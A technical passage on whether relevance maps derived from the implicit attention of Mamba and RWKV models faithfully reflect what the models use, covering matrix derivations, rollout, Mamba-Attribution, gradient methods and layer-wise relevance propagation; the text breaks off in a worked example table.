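# Testing the faithfulness of implicit attention explanations for Mamba and RWKV models

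## The maps under test and what faithfulness means

Mamba and RWKV are neural networks for sequences, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. Both appeared in 2023 as alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer uses attention, which compares each token (a piece of text or an image patch) with the others and computes a weight for every pair, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Mamba and RWKV instead use each new token to update a state of fixed size and never go back to the earlier tokens, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length.

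To investigate why a transformer labelled a photo "dog", one can look at which patches received attention weight, and a family of explanation methods is based on this idea. Mamba and RWKV don't compute such weights, but many of their layers can be rewritten as multiplication by a matrix that depends on the input. This implicit attention matrix has one entry for each pair of tokens. Researchers turn these matrices into relevance maps, which give each token a score for how much it mattered to a prediction. Experiments are needed to test whether the scores match what the model used.

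### Where the matrix comes from

Attention is effective and inefficient for the same reason, according to Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*: it does not compress the context at all. A recurrent model compresses everything into its state, and is only as good as that compression. Their remedy was to let the current token control what enters the state and what fades from it. They named the resulting recurrence S6. It runs separately on each channel, that is, on each coordinate of the vectors that represent the tokens. With a state of just one number, a channel computes

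$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The factor $a_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $b_t$ how strongly the new token enters it, and $c_t$ how the layer reads the state out. Starting from an empty state and substituting for three tokens gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= c_1 b_1\, x_1 \\
y_2 &= c_2 a_2 b_1\, x_1 + c_2 b_2\, x_2 \\
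y_3 &= c_3 a_3 a_2 b_1\, x_1 + c_3 a_3 b_2\, x_2 + c_3 b_3\, x_3 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The coefficients form a triangular matrix. Row $i$ holds the weight of each token that feeds output $i$, and the entries above the diagonal are zero because a token cannot affect earlier outputs.

The input shapes this matrix. Suppose, for example, that every $b$ and $c$ is 1 and $a_2 = 0.9$. If the third token mostly preserves the state, with $a_3 = 0.9$, the third row is (0.81, 0.9, 1). If the third token nearly resets the state, with $a_3 = 0.1$, the row is (0.09, 0.1, 1). The first two tokens are the same in both cases, but their weights are one ninth as large in the second.

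The real S6 layer has a state of $N$ numbers per channel, so the three factors become a diagonal matrix $\bar A_t$ and two vectors, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, carried out the same substitution and obtained, for $j \le i$,

$$\hat\alpha_{i,j} = C_i \Big( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar A_k \Big) \bar B_j .$$

This is the S6-only matrix. Read from right to left, each entry describes how the layer writes token $j$ into the state, decays it at every step up to $i$, and reads it out. A step size $\Delta_t$, which the layer computes from the token, controls both the decay and the writing. As Gu and Dao explain, a large $\Delta_t$ resets the state and takes in the current token, while a small one preserves the state and passes over the token. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, developed a parallel matrix view by recasting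 state-space models as multiplication by structured matrices, partly to obtain faster algorithms.

A transformer applies a softmax to each row of its attention matrix, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Mamba has no such step, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) point out in the conference version of their paper. Its $B$ and $C$ come from linear projections that can take either sign, so entries of the S6 matrix can be negative. A negative entry means that a positive input lowers the output of that one channel. The token may still support the predicted class, since later layers may use the channel with either sign.

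### Adding the rest of the Mamba block

S6 is only one part of a Mamba layer. Before it come a short convolution, which blends each token with a few of its predecessors, and an activation function called SiLU. After it comes a gate, a second branch of the network whose values multiply the output of S6. The S6-only matrix leaves all of these out. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, put them back and arrived at

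$$H = W' \hat\alpha Z M .$$

The factors act on the input from right to left:

- $M$ is the short convolution written as a matrix. It has a narrow band of non-zero entries and comes from trained weights alone, so it is the same for every input.
- $Z$ is the activation. SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid (a value between 0 and 1), so for a given input one can write it as a diagonal matrix that scales each position.
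- $\hat\alpha$ is the S6 matrix from above, which does the long-range mixing.
- $W'$ is the gate, again a diagonal matrix, with one number for each output position.

$M$ moves credit between neighbouring tokens in a map, while the gate multiplies each row by a single number. Within one channel, the gate therefore cannot change how the tokens in a row are ranked, except to reverse the ranking when the number is negative. The gate matters when a method averages over channels, because it determines how much each channel counts.

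Wolf and colleagues leave the layer's input and output linear projections out of $H$, reasoning that these mix channels rather than tokens, and they also ignore biases. Apart from these omissions, $H$ times the input equals the layer's output exactly.

### The RWKV matrix

In Receptance Weighted Key Value (*RWKV*; Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023), each token produces a key $k$, a value $v$ and a receptance $r$. The main operation is a weighted average of the values seen so far. A token's key sets its initial weight, $e^{k_j}$, which then shrinks by a factor $e^{-w}$ at each step. The decay rate $w$ is a trained constant for each channel, whereas Mamba's decay changes with the input. A second constant, $u$, adjusts the weight of the current token. The numerator and denominator of this average are running sums, so the model needs only a small state.

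Reading the weights straight off the average gives the RWKV matrix:

$$
\hat\alpha_{i,j} =
\begin{cases}
e^{-(i-1-j)w + k_j} / D_i & \text{if } j < i \\
e^{u + k_i} / D_i & \text{if } j = i \\
0 & \text{if } j > i
\end{cases}
\qquad
D_i = \sum_{m=1}^{i-1} e^{-(i-1-m)w + k_m} + e^{u + k_i} .
$$

Wolf and colleagues print a different version, which attaches the current token's key to every earlier token, so an earlier token's weight would not depend on that token's own key. This does not follow from the average they were rewriting and is presumably an indexing error.

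Every entry of the RWKV matrix is non-negative and each row sums to one, so at this stage it resembles a transformer's attention matrix more closely than Mamba's does. RWKV then applies a gate, the sigmoid of the receptance, which scales row $i$ by a number between 0 and 1. The full matrix is $H = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma(r))\,\hat\alpha$, and its rows sum to the gate values.

The formula also simplifies the model. RWKV computes keys, values and receptances from a blend of the current token and the one before it, which Peng and colleagues call token shift. Wolf and colleagues keep the shift for keys and receptances but ignore it for values, setting $v_t = x_t$. With the shift restored, part of the weight on each value would belong to the preceding token, much as $M$ redistributes credit in Mamba. The simplified matrix can therefore place credit one token too late. In the phrase "not good", for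 example, it might credit "good" for a contribution that came from "not". The matrix also omits RWKV's second sub-block, channel mixing, which blends adjacent tokens too.

### Vision Mamba and the CLS token

Most of the image results concern Vision Mamba (ViM), which Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2024) built by running Mamba layers over image patches. Image patches have no natural first or last, so each block scans them both forwards and backwards. Each direction has its own convolution and S6 recurrence, but the two share a gate, and the block adds their outputs. Ali and colleagues therefore add the two directions' matrices, and the sum has entries on both sides of the diagonal.

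ViM classifies an image by inserting an extra token, the CLS token, and predicting from that token's final state. The CLS row of an implicit attention matrix gives the weight of each patch in the CLS token's output. Reshaping this row to the grid of patches produces the explanation map. The same method works for text if one appends a CLS token to the sentence and fine-tunes the model to classify from it.

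Zhu and colleagues put the CLS token in the middle of the sequence by default because this gave the best accuracy on ImageNet (76.1%, against 75.2% with the token at the start). In that position, the token receives information from the first half of the patches through the forward scan and from the second half through the backward scan. When Ali and colleagues averaged the CLS row over many test images, they found that patches near the CLS token had more influence. Some of what a map shows may therefore reflect the layout of the sequence rather than the content of the image.

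The small version of ViM, ViM-S, cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches. It has 24 blocks with 768 channels each, and each channel has one matrix per direction, so a single image yields 36,864 matrices, each 197 by 197. A transformer has one matrix per attention head, and a comparable small model has only a handful of heads per layer. Methods such as attention rollout and Mamba-Attribution combine a model's matrices into one score per patch.

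### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that papers on explanation often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. If a classifier recognises sheep by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass, which looks wrong to people. They would find a map that highlights the sheep more convincing, but it would mislead them about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

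They therefore hold that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of the explanation nor human labels. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and human labels record what the model should have done. By that standard, comparing a map with a hand-drawn outline of the object measures plausibility. So does comparing it with where people look, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) does for several kinds of image model, including Mamba. Masking the supposedly important tokens and observing the output comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because the score depends only on the model's behaviour.

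One reason to test the maps, even though $H$ times the input reproduces the layer's output, is that each $H$ is only guaranteed to do so for the input it was computed from. In the three-token example, the inputs are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the third token triggers the near-reset. The output is 0.09 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.69, most of it from the third token. Blanking out that token sets its value to 0 and prevents the reset, so the output becomes 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71. Removing the largest positive contributor has more than doubled the output. $H$ is exact in both cases, but it is a different matrix in each, and neither matrix shows how the third token changed the weights of the other two.

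*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and aims to keep its total unchanged. A plain gradient-based version does not keep the total unchanged in the S6 layer, again because the decay, write and read parameters depend on the input.

Each matrix exactly reproduces the output of only one channel in one layer. Each channel multiplies its own matrix by its own input, so a map that averages 768 of these matrices no longer reproduces any output of the network. Even an exact matrix may not be unique, since different matrices can give the same output for the same input.

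The point also holds for explanations that account for the model's output far more carefully. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) traces the score of VMamba, another image model of the Mamba family, back to the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a reference image. Kakati and Puhan call this completeness "an accounting property" that does not by itself imply faithfulness, and they test for faithfulness separately.

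Ali and colleagues concede something similar when they cite "Attention is not Explanation". They argue that attention has still proved useful for explaining transformers. That is a fair reason to try the same approach on Mamba, but it does not show that the resulting maps are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat any claim that a model is interpretable by design as unproven until someone tests it.

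They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input. This approach seems right for these maps, because a map with one score per token assumes that tokens contribute independently, whereas Gu and Dao designed Mamba so that one token can change how much the others count.

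## Turning implicit attention into a score for each token

Each layer of ViM-Tiny, the smallest Vision Mamba, produces 384 implicit attention matrices, one per channel. A layer of DeiT-Tiny, a transformer of similar size, produces three, one per attention head. To turn ViM-Tiny's matrices into a relevance map, a method has to combine them across channels and layers and choose which row of the result to read.

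Ali and colleagues adapted three methods from work on transformers: raw attention, attention rollout, and an attribution method that takes the predicted class into account. They applied them to S6-only matrices, and Wolf and colleagues later put the fuller matrix $H$ into the same formulas. All three methods average over the $D$ channels. If $\alpha^{\lambda,d}$ is the matrix of channel $d$ in layer $\lambda$ (for Vision Mamba, the sum of the forward and backward matrices), the layer's average is

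$$A^{\lambda} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha^{\lambda,d} .$$

Averaging over channels loses information. Mamba's implicit attention weights can be negative, unlike a transformer's, so a token with a weight of +1 in one channel and −1 in another averages to zero, the same as a token that neither channel uses.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025) avoid the average in *LATIM*. They point out that there are too many matrices to inspect by hand (a Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels) and that it is unclear how to reduce them to one plot per layer. They instead estimate the vector that each token adds to the layer's output, after the gate and the output projection. The simplest variant scores each token by the length of this vector, so a token that adds +1 to one coordinate and −1 to another scores $\sqrt{2}$ rather than 0. But a length has no sign, so it can't separate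 evidence for a class from evidence against it.

### Raw attention

Raw attention averages a second time, over the $\Lambda$ layers, and reads off the CLS row:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{\Lambda} A^{\lambda}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,j} .$$

Ali and colleagues compute "raw attention" by averaging over layers because this gave the best results. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use the same term for the last block's attention map alone, and they argue that averaging over layers blurs the signal.

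Either way, the method assumes that position $j$ still represents patch $j$ in the deeper layers. This assumption becomes less accurate with depth because each layer mixes the tokens. By layer 20, a weight on position $j$ applies to a blend of many patches.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to trace these blends back to the input. A transformer layer adds the output of its attention step to its input through a skip connection. With attention matrix $W$ and token vectors $V$, and ignoring the rest of the layer, the next layer receives $V + WV = (I + W)V$. Rollout rescales $I + W$ to $0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$, so that each row sums to one, and multiplies the matrices of all the layers together.

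They read each entry as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Multiplying the entries along a path gives the proportion that travels along it, and the matrix product adds up all the paths.

For Mamba, Ali and colleagues use the averaged implicit attention and leave out the rescaling:

$$\rho = (I + A^{\Lambda})(I + A^{\Lambda-1})\cdots(I + A^{1}) .$$

The CLS row of $\rho$ is the relevance map. With two layers, the product expands to $I + A^1 + A^2 + A^2A^1$. Raw attention is the average of the two middle terms. Rollout adds the last term, which accounts for tokens that influence the CLS token through other tokens.

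Leaving out the factor of 0.5 doesn't change the relative scores in a transformer map, because the factor scales every score equally. The scores do depend on the balance between $I$ and $A$. In a transformer, the rows of both matrices sum to 1, so the skip connection and the attention count equally. The rows of Mamba's $A$ have no fixed sum, so a layer with large entries counts for more. RWKV's rows sum to less than 1, so the skip connection always counts for more than the mixing.

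Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 for its rollout. They also compared both methods with input gradients on DistilBERT, a larger pre-trained model, using sentiment classification. There, raw attention and rollout correlated only weakly with the gradients (0.09 and 0.13). The evidence that rollout tracks importance was mixed before anyone applied it to Mamba.

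Rollout also leaves out everything a layer does besides mixing tokens, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

### A two-layer example

Take three tokens and read the map from the last one. Suppose the last row of $I + A^2$ is $(-0.2,\ 0.7,\ 1.4)$ and

$$
I + A^1 =
\begin{pmatrix}
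1.5 & 0 & 0 \\
0.2 & 1.6 & 0 \\
0.1 & 0.4 & 1.5
\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Token 1 can reach the last position by three paths. It can stay at position 1 through the first layer, or move to position 2 or 3 there, and the second layer then carries it to the end. Its score is the sum

$$(-0.2)(1.5) + (0.7)(0.2) + (1.4)(0.1) = -0.30 + 0.14 + 0.14 = -0.02 .$$

Tokens 2 and 3 score 1.68 and 2.10. Token 1 looks irrelevant because the sizeable weights on its paths almost cancel.

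Setting the negative entry to zero before multiplying gives token 1 a score of 0.28, while taking its absolute value gives 0.58. The other two scores don't change. In a longer sequence with another token at 0.4, token 1 would rank below that token under the first rule and above it under the second.

The arithmetic doesn't determine which rule is right. Abnar and Zuidema interpret an entry as a proportion of information, which doesn't work when the entry is negative. But keeping the sign isn't clearly right either, because an entry's sign doesn't show whether the token supports the class. RWKV has no negative entries, so it avoids this problem.

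The example also shows how much the identity matrix contributes. Raw attention would give $(-0.05,\ 0.55,\ 0.45)$ and rank token 2 first, whereas rollout ranks token 3 first. The skip connections alone add 1 to token 3's score, which would otherwise be 1.10. This addition is harmless when the last token is a CLS token, because the map drops the CLS token's score for itself. In a language model, the last token is part of the text, so the map keeps its inflated score.

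### Mamba-Attribution

Rollout produces the same map for every class. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the explanation for "cat" would be identical to the explanation for "dog". Chefer and colleagues also object that rollout doesn't distinguish contributions for a decision from contributions against it. Their own method replaces each layer's matrix with

$$\bar A^{b} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{b,h} \odot R^{b,h}\right)^{+}\right]$$

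and then multiplies the layers together as before. Here $b$ numbers the blocks and $h$ the heads. $\nabla A$ is the gradient, which measures how the score of the chosen class would respond to a small change in each attention weight. $R$ holds relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of methods to which MambaLRP belongs. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative products to zero (clamping), and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads.

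Ali and colleagues made two changes for Mamba. They take the gradient at the block's output, $\hat y'$, instead of at the attention matrix, so that it reflects the gate as well as S6. They also replace the LRP scores with the implicit attention matrix itself, because they found that this gave better maps. The result is Mamba-Attribution:

$$\beta^{\lambda} = I + \left(\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\nabla \hat y'^{\lambda,d}\right] \odot \mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\alpha^{\lambda,d}\right]\right)^{+} .$$

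Mamba-Attribution also changes the order of operations, which its paper doesn't discuss. Chefer and colleagues multiply the gradients by the attention and clamp the result within each head, then average over heads, whereas Mamba-Attribution first averages the gradients and the attention separately over channels, then multiplies the averages and clamps the result.

The order matters because multiplying attention by gradient is meant to handle channels of opposite sign. Suppose a token has attention +1 and gradient +1 in one channel, and −1 and −1 in another. Both products are +1, so the token supports the class through both channels (assuming positive inputs). Multiplying before averaging, as in the transformer method, gives the token a score of 1. Averaging first gives 0 × 0 = 0.

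Averaging first can also wrongly give a token a positive score. If the attention values are 3 and −1 and the gradients are −1 and 3, both products are −3 and the transformer order gives 0. But the attention and gradient averages are both 1, so their product is positive. One reason to average first may be that $\hat y'$ comes after the output projection, which mixes the channels, so its gradients no longer match the attention matrices one to one.

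The formula also doesn't specify how to apply the averaged gradient, which has one value per token, to the attention matrix, which has one value per pair of tokens. If each gradient value scales a row, every patch in a layer's CLS row gets the same factor, so the gradient can't change how the patches rank within that layer except by reversing their order. If each value scales a column, the final layer contributes nothing about the patches, because the class score at that depth depends only on the CLS token.

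### Choosing how to aggregate and clamp

Ali and colleagues compared several variants on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of photos with object masks. In the table below, mIoU measures the overlap between the highlighted region and the mask. Mean average precision also compares the map with the mask, but without a cut-off between highlighted and other pixels. Both are percentages where higher is better.

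| Method | Variant | mIoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Mean over channels | 51.51 | 80.78 |
| Rollout | Maximum over channels | 48.73 | 79.41 |
| Rollout | Minimum over channels | 34.71 | 66.31 |
| Rollout | Product over channels | 50.46 | 74.16 |
| Mamba-Attribution | Negative products set to zero | 54.24 | 81.70 |
| Mamba-Attribution | No clamping | 48.71 | 80.95 |
| Mamba-Attribution | Absolute values | 48.16 | 81.12 |

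The mean has the best mIoU among the rollout variants, by a small margin. Multiplying the channels together lowers mIoU by about one point but raises pixel accuracy from 71.01% to 74.04%. Discarding the lowest 20% to 80% of attention scores before averaging lowers mIoU by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Only the minimum performs very poorly, perhaps because it ranks each patch by its most negative weight in any channel.

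Clamping matters more. Without it, Mamba-Attribution falls below plain rollout on mIoU, so adding gradients alone doesn't improve the map. But removing clamping changes mean average precision by less than one point. This suggests that clamping helps mainly by changing which patches fall above the cut-off, and less by ranking them better.

A similar comparison on text used a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba language model. The activation score comes from restoring tokens to a blanked-out text, starting with the most relevant, and higher is better. The pruning score measures how much the output changes as the least relevant tokens are removed, and lower is better.

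| Variant | Activation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.915 | 1.765 |
| Mean over channels | 0.881 | 2.102 |
| Maximum over channels | 0.842 | 1.899 |
| Minimum over channels | 0.761 | 2.344 |
| No clamping | 0.756 | 2.421 |

The first two rows are puzzling, because Mamba-Attribution uses the mean over channels. Possibly the mean, maximum and minimum rows refer to plain rollout, as they do for images, but Ali and colleagues don't explain the difference. The mean does better than the maximum here on activation but worse on pruning. The text comparison doesn't include absolute values.

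Ali and colleagues use the same kinds of test to judge the finished methods. The best variants' scores (51.51 and 54.24 for images, 0.915 and 1.765 for text) are also their main results, and they mention no separate data for choosing between variants. They say they also averaged raw attention over layers and dropped the LRP scores because this gave better results. Some of the methods' success in the tests therefore comes from selecting the variants that did best.

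With so few variants, luck probably can't explain a gap of five points. A more serious concern is that the image test measures agreement with hand-drawn masks, which is a measure of plausibility. The published image results therefore support clamping as a way to make maps more plausible. The evidence for text is stronger because it comes from masking tokens, and clamping wins there by a wide margin.

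The ablations don't establish how much the multiplication across layers contributes. Chefer and colleagues found that it contributes little for a transformer. Using only the block nearest the output lowered their method's mIoU from 61.95 to 59.93, while using only a block near the input lowered it to 39.06.

### Which row to read, and the pull of position

The right row is the one for the token the model predicts from. In a classifier, this is the CLS token, and one drops its score for itself. For images, one also enlarges the grid of patch scores to the size of the photo by interpolation. A language model predicts the next word from the final state of the last token, so Ali and colleagues use the last row. In the text classifiers of Wolf and colleagues, the CLS token has to come at the end, because these models process text in one direction and an earlier CLS token would contain no information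 from the words after it.

Ali and colleagues describe their method for Vision Mamba with the CLS token at the end of the sequence, for simplicity, but their code links to weights for a model that has it in the middle. The 196 patches of ViM-S form a 14-by-14 grid, so the token falls between the seventh and eighth rows. Its neighbours in the sequence are the last patch of the seventh row and the first patch of the eighth, which are on opposite sides of the image.

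The decay in the S6 matrix gives more weight to patches close to the CLS token. If every step kept 95% of the state, moving one row further away would roughly halve a patch's weight, and the first patch, 98 steps away, would keep less than 1%. Real decays vary with the channel and the input. Ali and colleagues observed that nearby patches had extra influence both when the token was in the middle and when it was at the start, so the content of the photos can't be the whole explanation.

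This isn't necessarily a fault in the maps, because a faithful map should show it if the model relies more on those patches. But it complicates the tests. Objects in ImageNet photos tend to be near the centre, so a map that favours the middle rows could match the object masks fairly well without containing anything specific to the image. Using the average CLS row as a fixed map for every photo would be a good baseline for measuring this, but Ali and colleagues don't include one. They suggest that a CLS token without a place in the sequence might be a better design.

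Language models have a different position problem, because their tokens can't attend to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout then favours early tokens, and they recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and everything before it. With the skip connection at half weight, the last token's row after one layer is (0.17, 0.17, 0.67), so the first two tokens score equally. After two layers it is (0.32, 0.24, 0.44). The first token now scores higher than the second, although no layer's attention favours it, because more paths lead back to it.

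*AtMan* (2023) reports the opposite distortion. In a transformer that reads in one direction, rollout assigned most of the relevance to the last two image patches, and the paper suggests that the same restriction on attention may be the cause. In Mamba, decay favours recent tokens while rollout's extra paths favour early ones. The formula alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger, and Ali and colleagues don't correct for either.

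### The cost of the maps

The full matrices of ViM-S for a single image contain about 1.4 billion entries, counting zeros, while the CLS rows contain about 7 million. Ali and colleagues therefore compute only the CLS rows. Computing each entry's product of decays from scratch takes on the order of $\Lambda D L^2 N$ operations, for $L$ tokens and a state of $N$ numbers. Neighbouring entries share all but one factor, so a running product reduces this to $\Lambda D L N$. Averaging each layer before starting the next reduces the memory from $\Lambda D L$ to $D L$.

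Raw attention needs only one row per layer. Rollout needs more, since it multiplies the last layer's CLS row by the whole matrix of the layer before, and so on down. In principle, it can still avoid building those matrices by passing the row through each channel's recurrence in reverse, because averaging and matrix multiplication are both linear. The computation would then grow in proportion to $L$.

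Mamba-Attribution can't use this shortcut because it needs the sign of every entry in the averaged matrix before it can set the negative products to zero. The computation it requires therefore grows with the square of the sequence length, which Ali and colleagues list as a main limitation of their approach. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the matrix of a single channel has 100 million entries, and Mamba itself can run without forming it.

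## Gradient and relevance-propagation baselines

Gradient methods need no attention matrix. Standard software computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every input in one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared several gradient methods with rollout and Mamba-Attribution. They also found where the simplest one, Gradient × Input, goes wrong inside a Mamba model, and built MambaLRP by fixing those problems. MambaLRP is closely related to implicit attention.

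### Gradient × Input

If $f$ is the score of the chosen class before the softmax, Gradient × Input gives input feature $x_i$ the relevance

$$R(x_i) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} .$$

A token consists of many numbers, so its relevance is the sum of these products.

In a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by its input gives relevances that add up exactly to the output. If $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and the inputs are 1 and 2, the relevances are 3 and −4, and the output is −1. People who debug linear models routinely inspect these products, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In a deep network, the gradient is the natural counterpart of a coefficient.

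A gradient only describes how the output changes near an input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem, known as saturation, with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no relevance, although it is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

Multiplying by the input also gives zero relevance to every pixel with the value 0, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe in *SmoothGrad*. If 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. In the image experiments on MambaLRP, 0 instead stands for the average ImageNet colour. Those experiments also mask pixels by setting them to 0, so masking an average-coloured pixel changes nothing, which is consistent with its zero relevance.

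### SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Raw gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photo so slightly that the two ends of the change looked identical and the classification never altered, yet the gradient for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

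$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k) .$$

Adding noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the input barely changed the maps. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, largely by whether the highlights fell on the object, so their evidence concerns plausibility. They acknowledge that the noise in the original maps could accurately reflect what the network does.

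Integrated Gradients also averages, but its main target is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image or an all-zero text embedding, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method satisfies completeness, as MambaLIFT does. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

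Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Averaging over several paths can satisfy the same conditions and give a different answer. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

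### Relevance propagation and the conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score as the relevance of the output. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to its inputs, and the total has to stay the same at every layer:

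$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} .$$

This is the conservation rule. The usual way to satisfy it is to split a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to neuron $k$, it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k .$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −3 to a neuron whose output and relevance are both 2. Dividing the relevance in proportion to their signed contributions gives them 5 and −3, while dividing it by absolute size gives them 1.25 and 0.75. Both splits add up to 2, but the second makes the opposing input look supportive. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to warn that conservation alone doesn't determine the explanation or guarantee that it is meaningful.

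Real networks also contain biases, constants that a layer adds to its output. A bias receives a share of the relevance, which stays there because the bias has no input to pass it to (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*). Conservation is therefore only approximate in most networks.

LRP's basic rule coincides with Gradient × Input when every nonlinearity is a ReLU, as *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) notes. A ReLU outputs either its input or zero, and in both cases the slope times the input equals the output. Checking whether this equality holds is a way to diagnose other networks. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues compared total Gradient × Input on both sides of each transformer component. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did the same for Mamba and found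 three components where the totals differ.

### Three breaks in the Mamba block

**The SiLU activation.** SiLU computes $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. This and the next example assume that the output is the class score. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope there is 1.09 rather than 0.88 because increasing $x$ also increases the sigmoid, so Gradient × Input gives a relevance of 2.18. This exceeds the output by 0.42, which is the term $x^2 \sigma'(x)$.

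For negative inputs, the error can reverse the sign of the relevance. At $x = -2$, SiLU outputs −0.24, but its slope is negative there, so the relevance is +0.18.

MambaLRP treats the sigmoid factor as a constant in the backward pass. The slope at $x = 2$ becomes 0.88, so the relevance is 1.76, equal to the output.

A Mamba block multiplies the output of S6 by a gate computed from the same input. Suppose the two branches are $3x$ and $2x$, so their product is $6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the output is 6 and the slope is 12, so the relevance (slope times input) is 12. This is twice the output because each branch receives the full output as relevance.

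Doubling relevance at each gate can change how the tokens rank, because the doubling isn't uniform. Relevance that passes through the skip connection around a block isn't doubled, so across many blocks, paths through more gates gain weight relative to the others.

MambaLRP passes half the relevance through each branch, 3 and 3 in the example. One could instead hold the gate constant and give all 6 to the S6 branch, which also conserves the total. Arras and colleagues favour that rule for LSTMs, an older type of gated recurrent network, because they see a gate as controlling the flow of information rather than being information itself. They also argue that a sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so only the signal can make the product zero. This second argument doesn't apply to Mamba, whose gate uses SiLU and can be zero or negative.

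Equal splitting also has a precedent in 2018 work on LSTMs, according to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019). Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer it because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient, and it also did better in their masking tests.

In the S6 recurrence, Gradient × Input also counts a token's effect on the parameters $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$, which breaks conservation of relevance. MambaLRP removes this effect by holding all three parameters constant at their values for the given input. The layer then behaves like a linear recurrence, and conservation holds at every step.

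A two-token example shows what this does to the scores. Let the second token also determine how much of the first survives:

$$y = (1 - x_2)\,x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_1 = 1, \quad x_2 = 0.5 .$$

The output is 1.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
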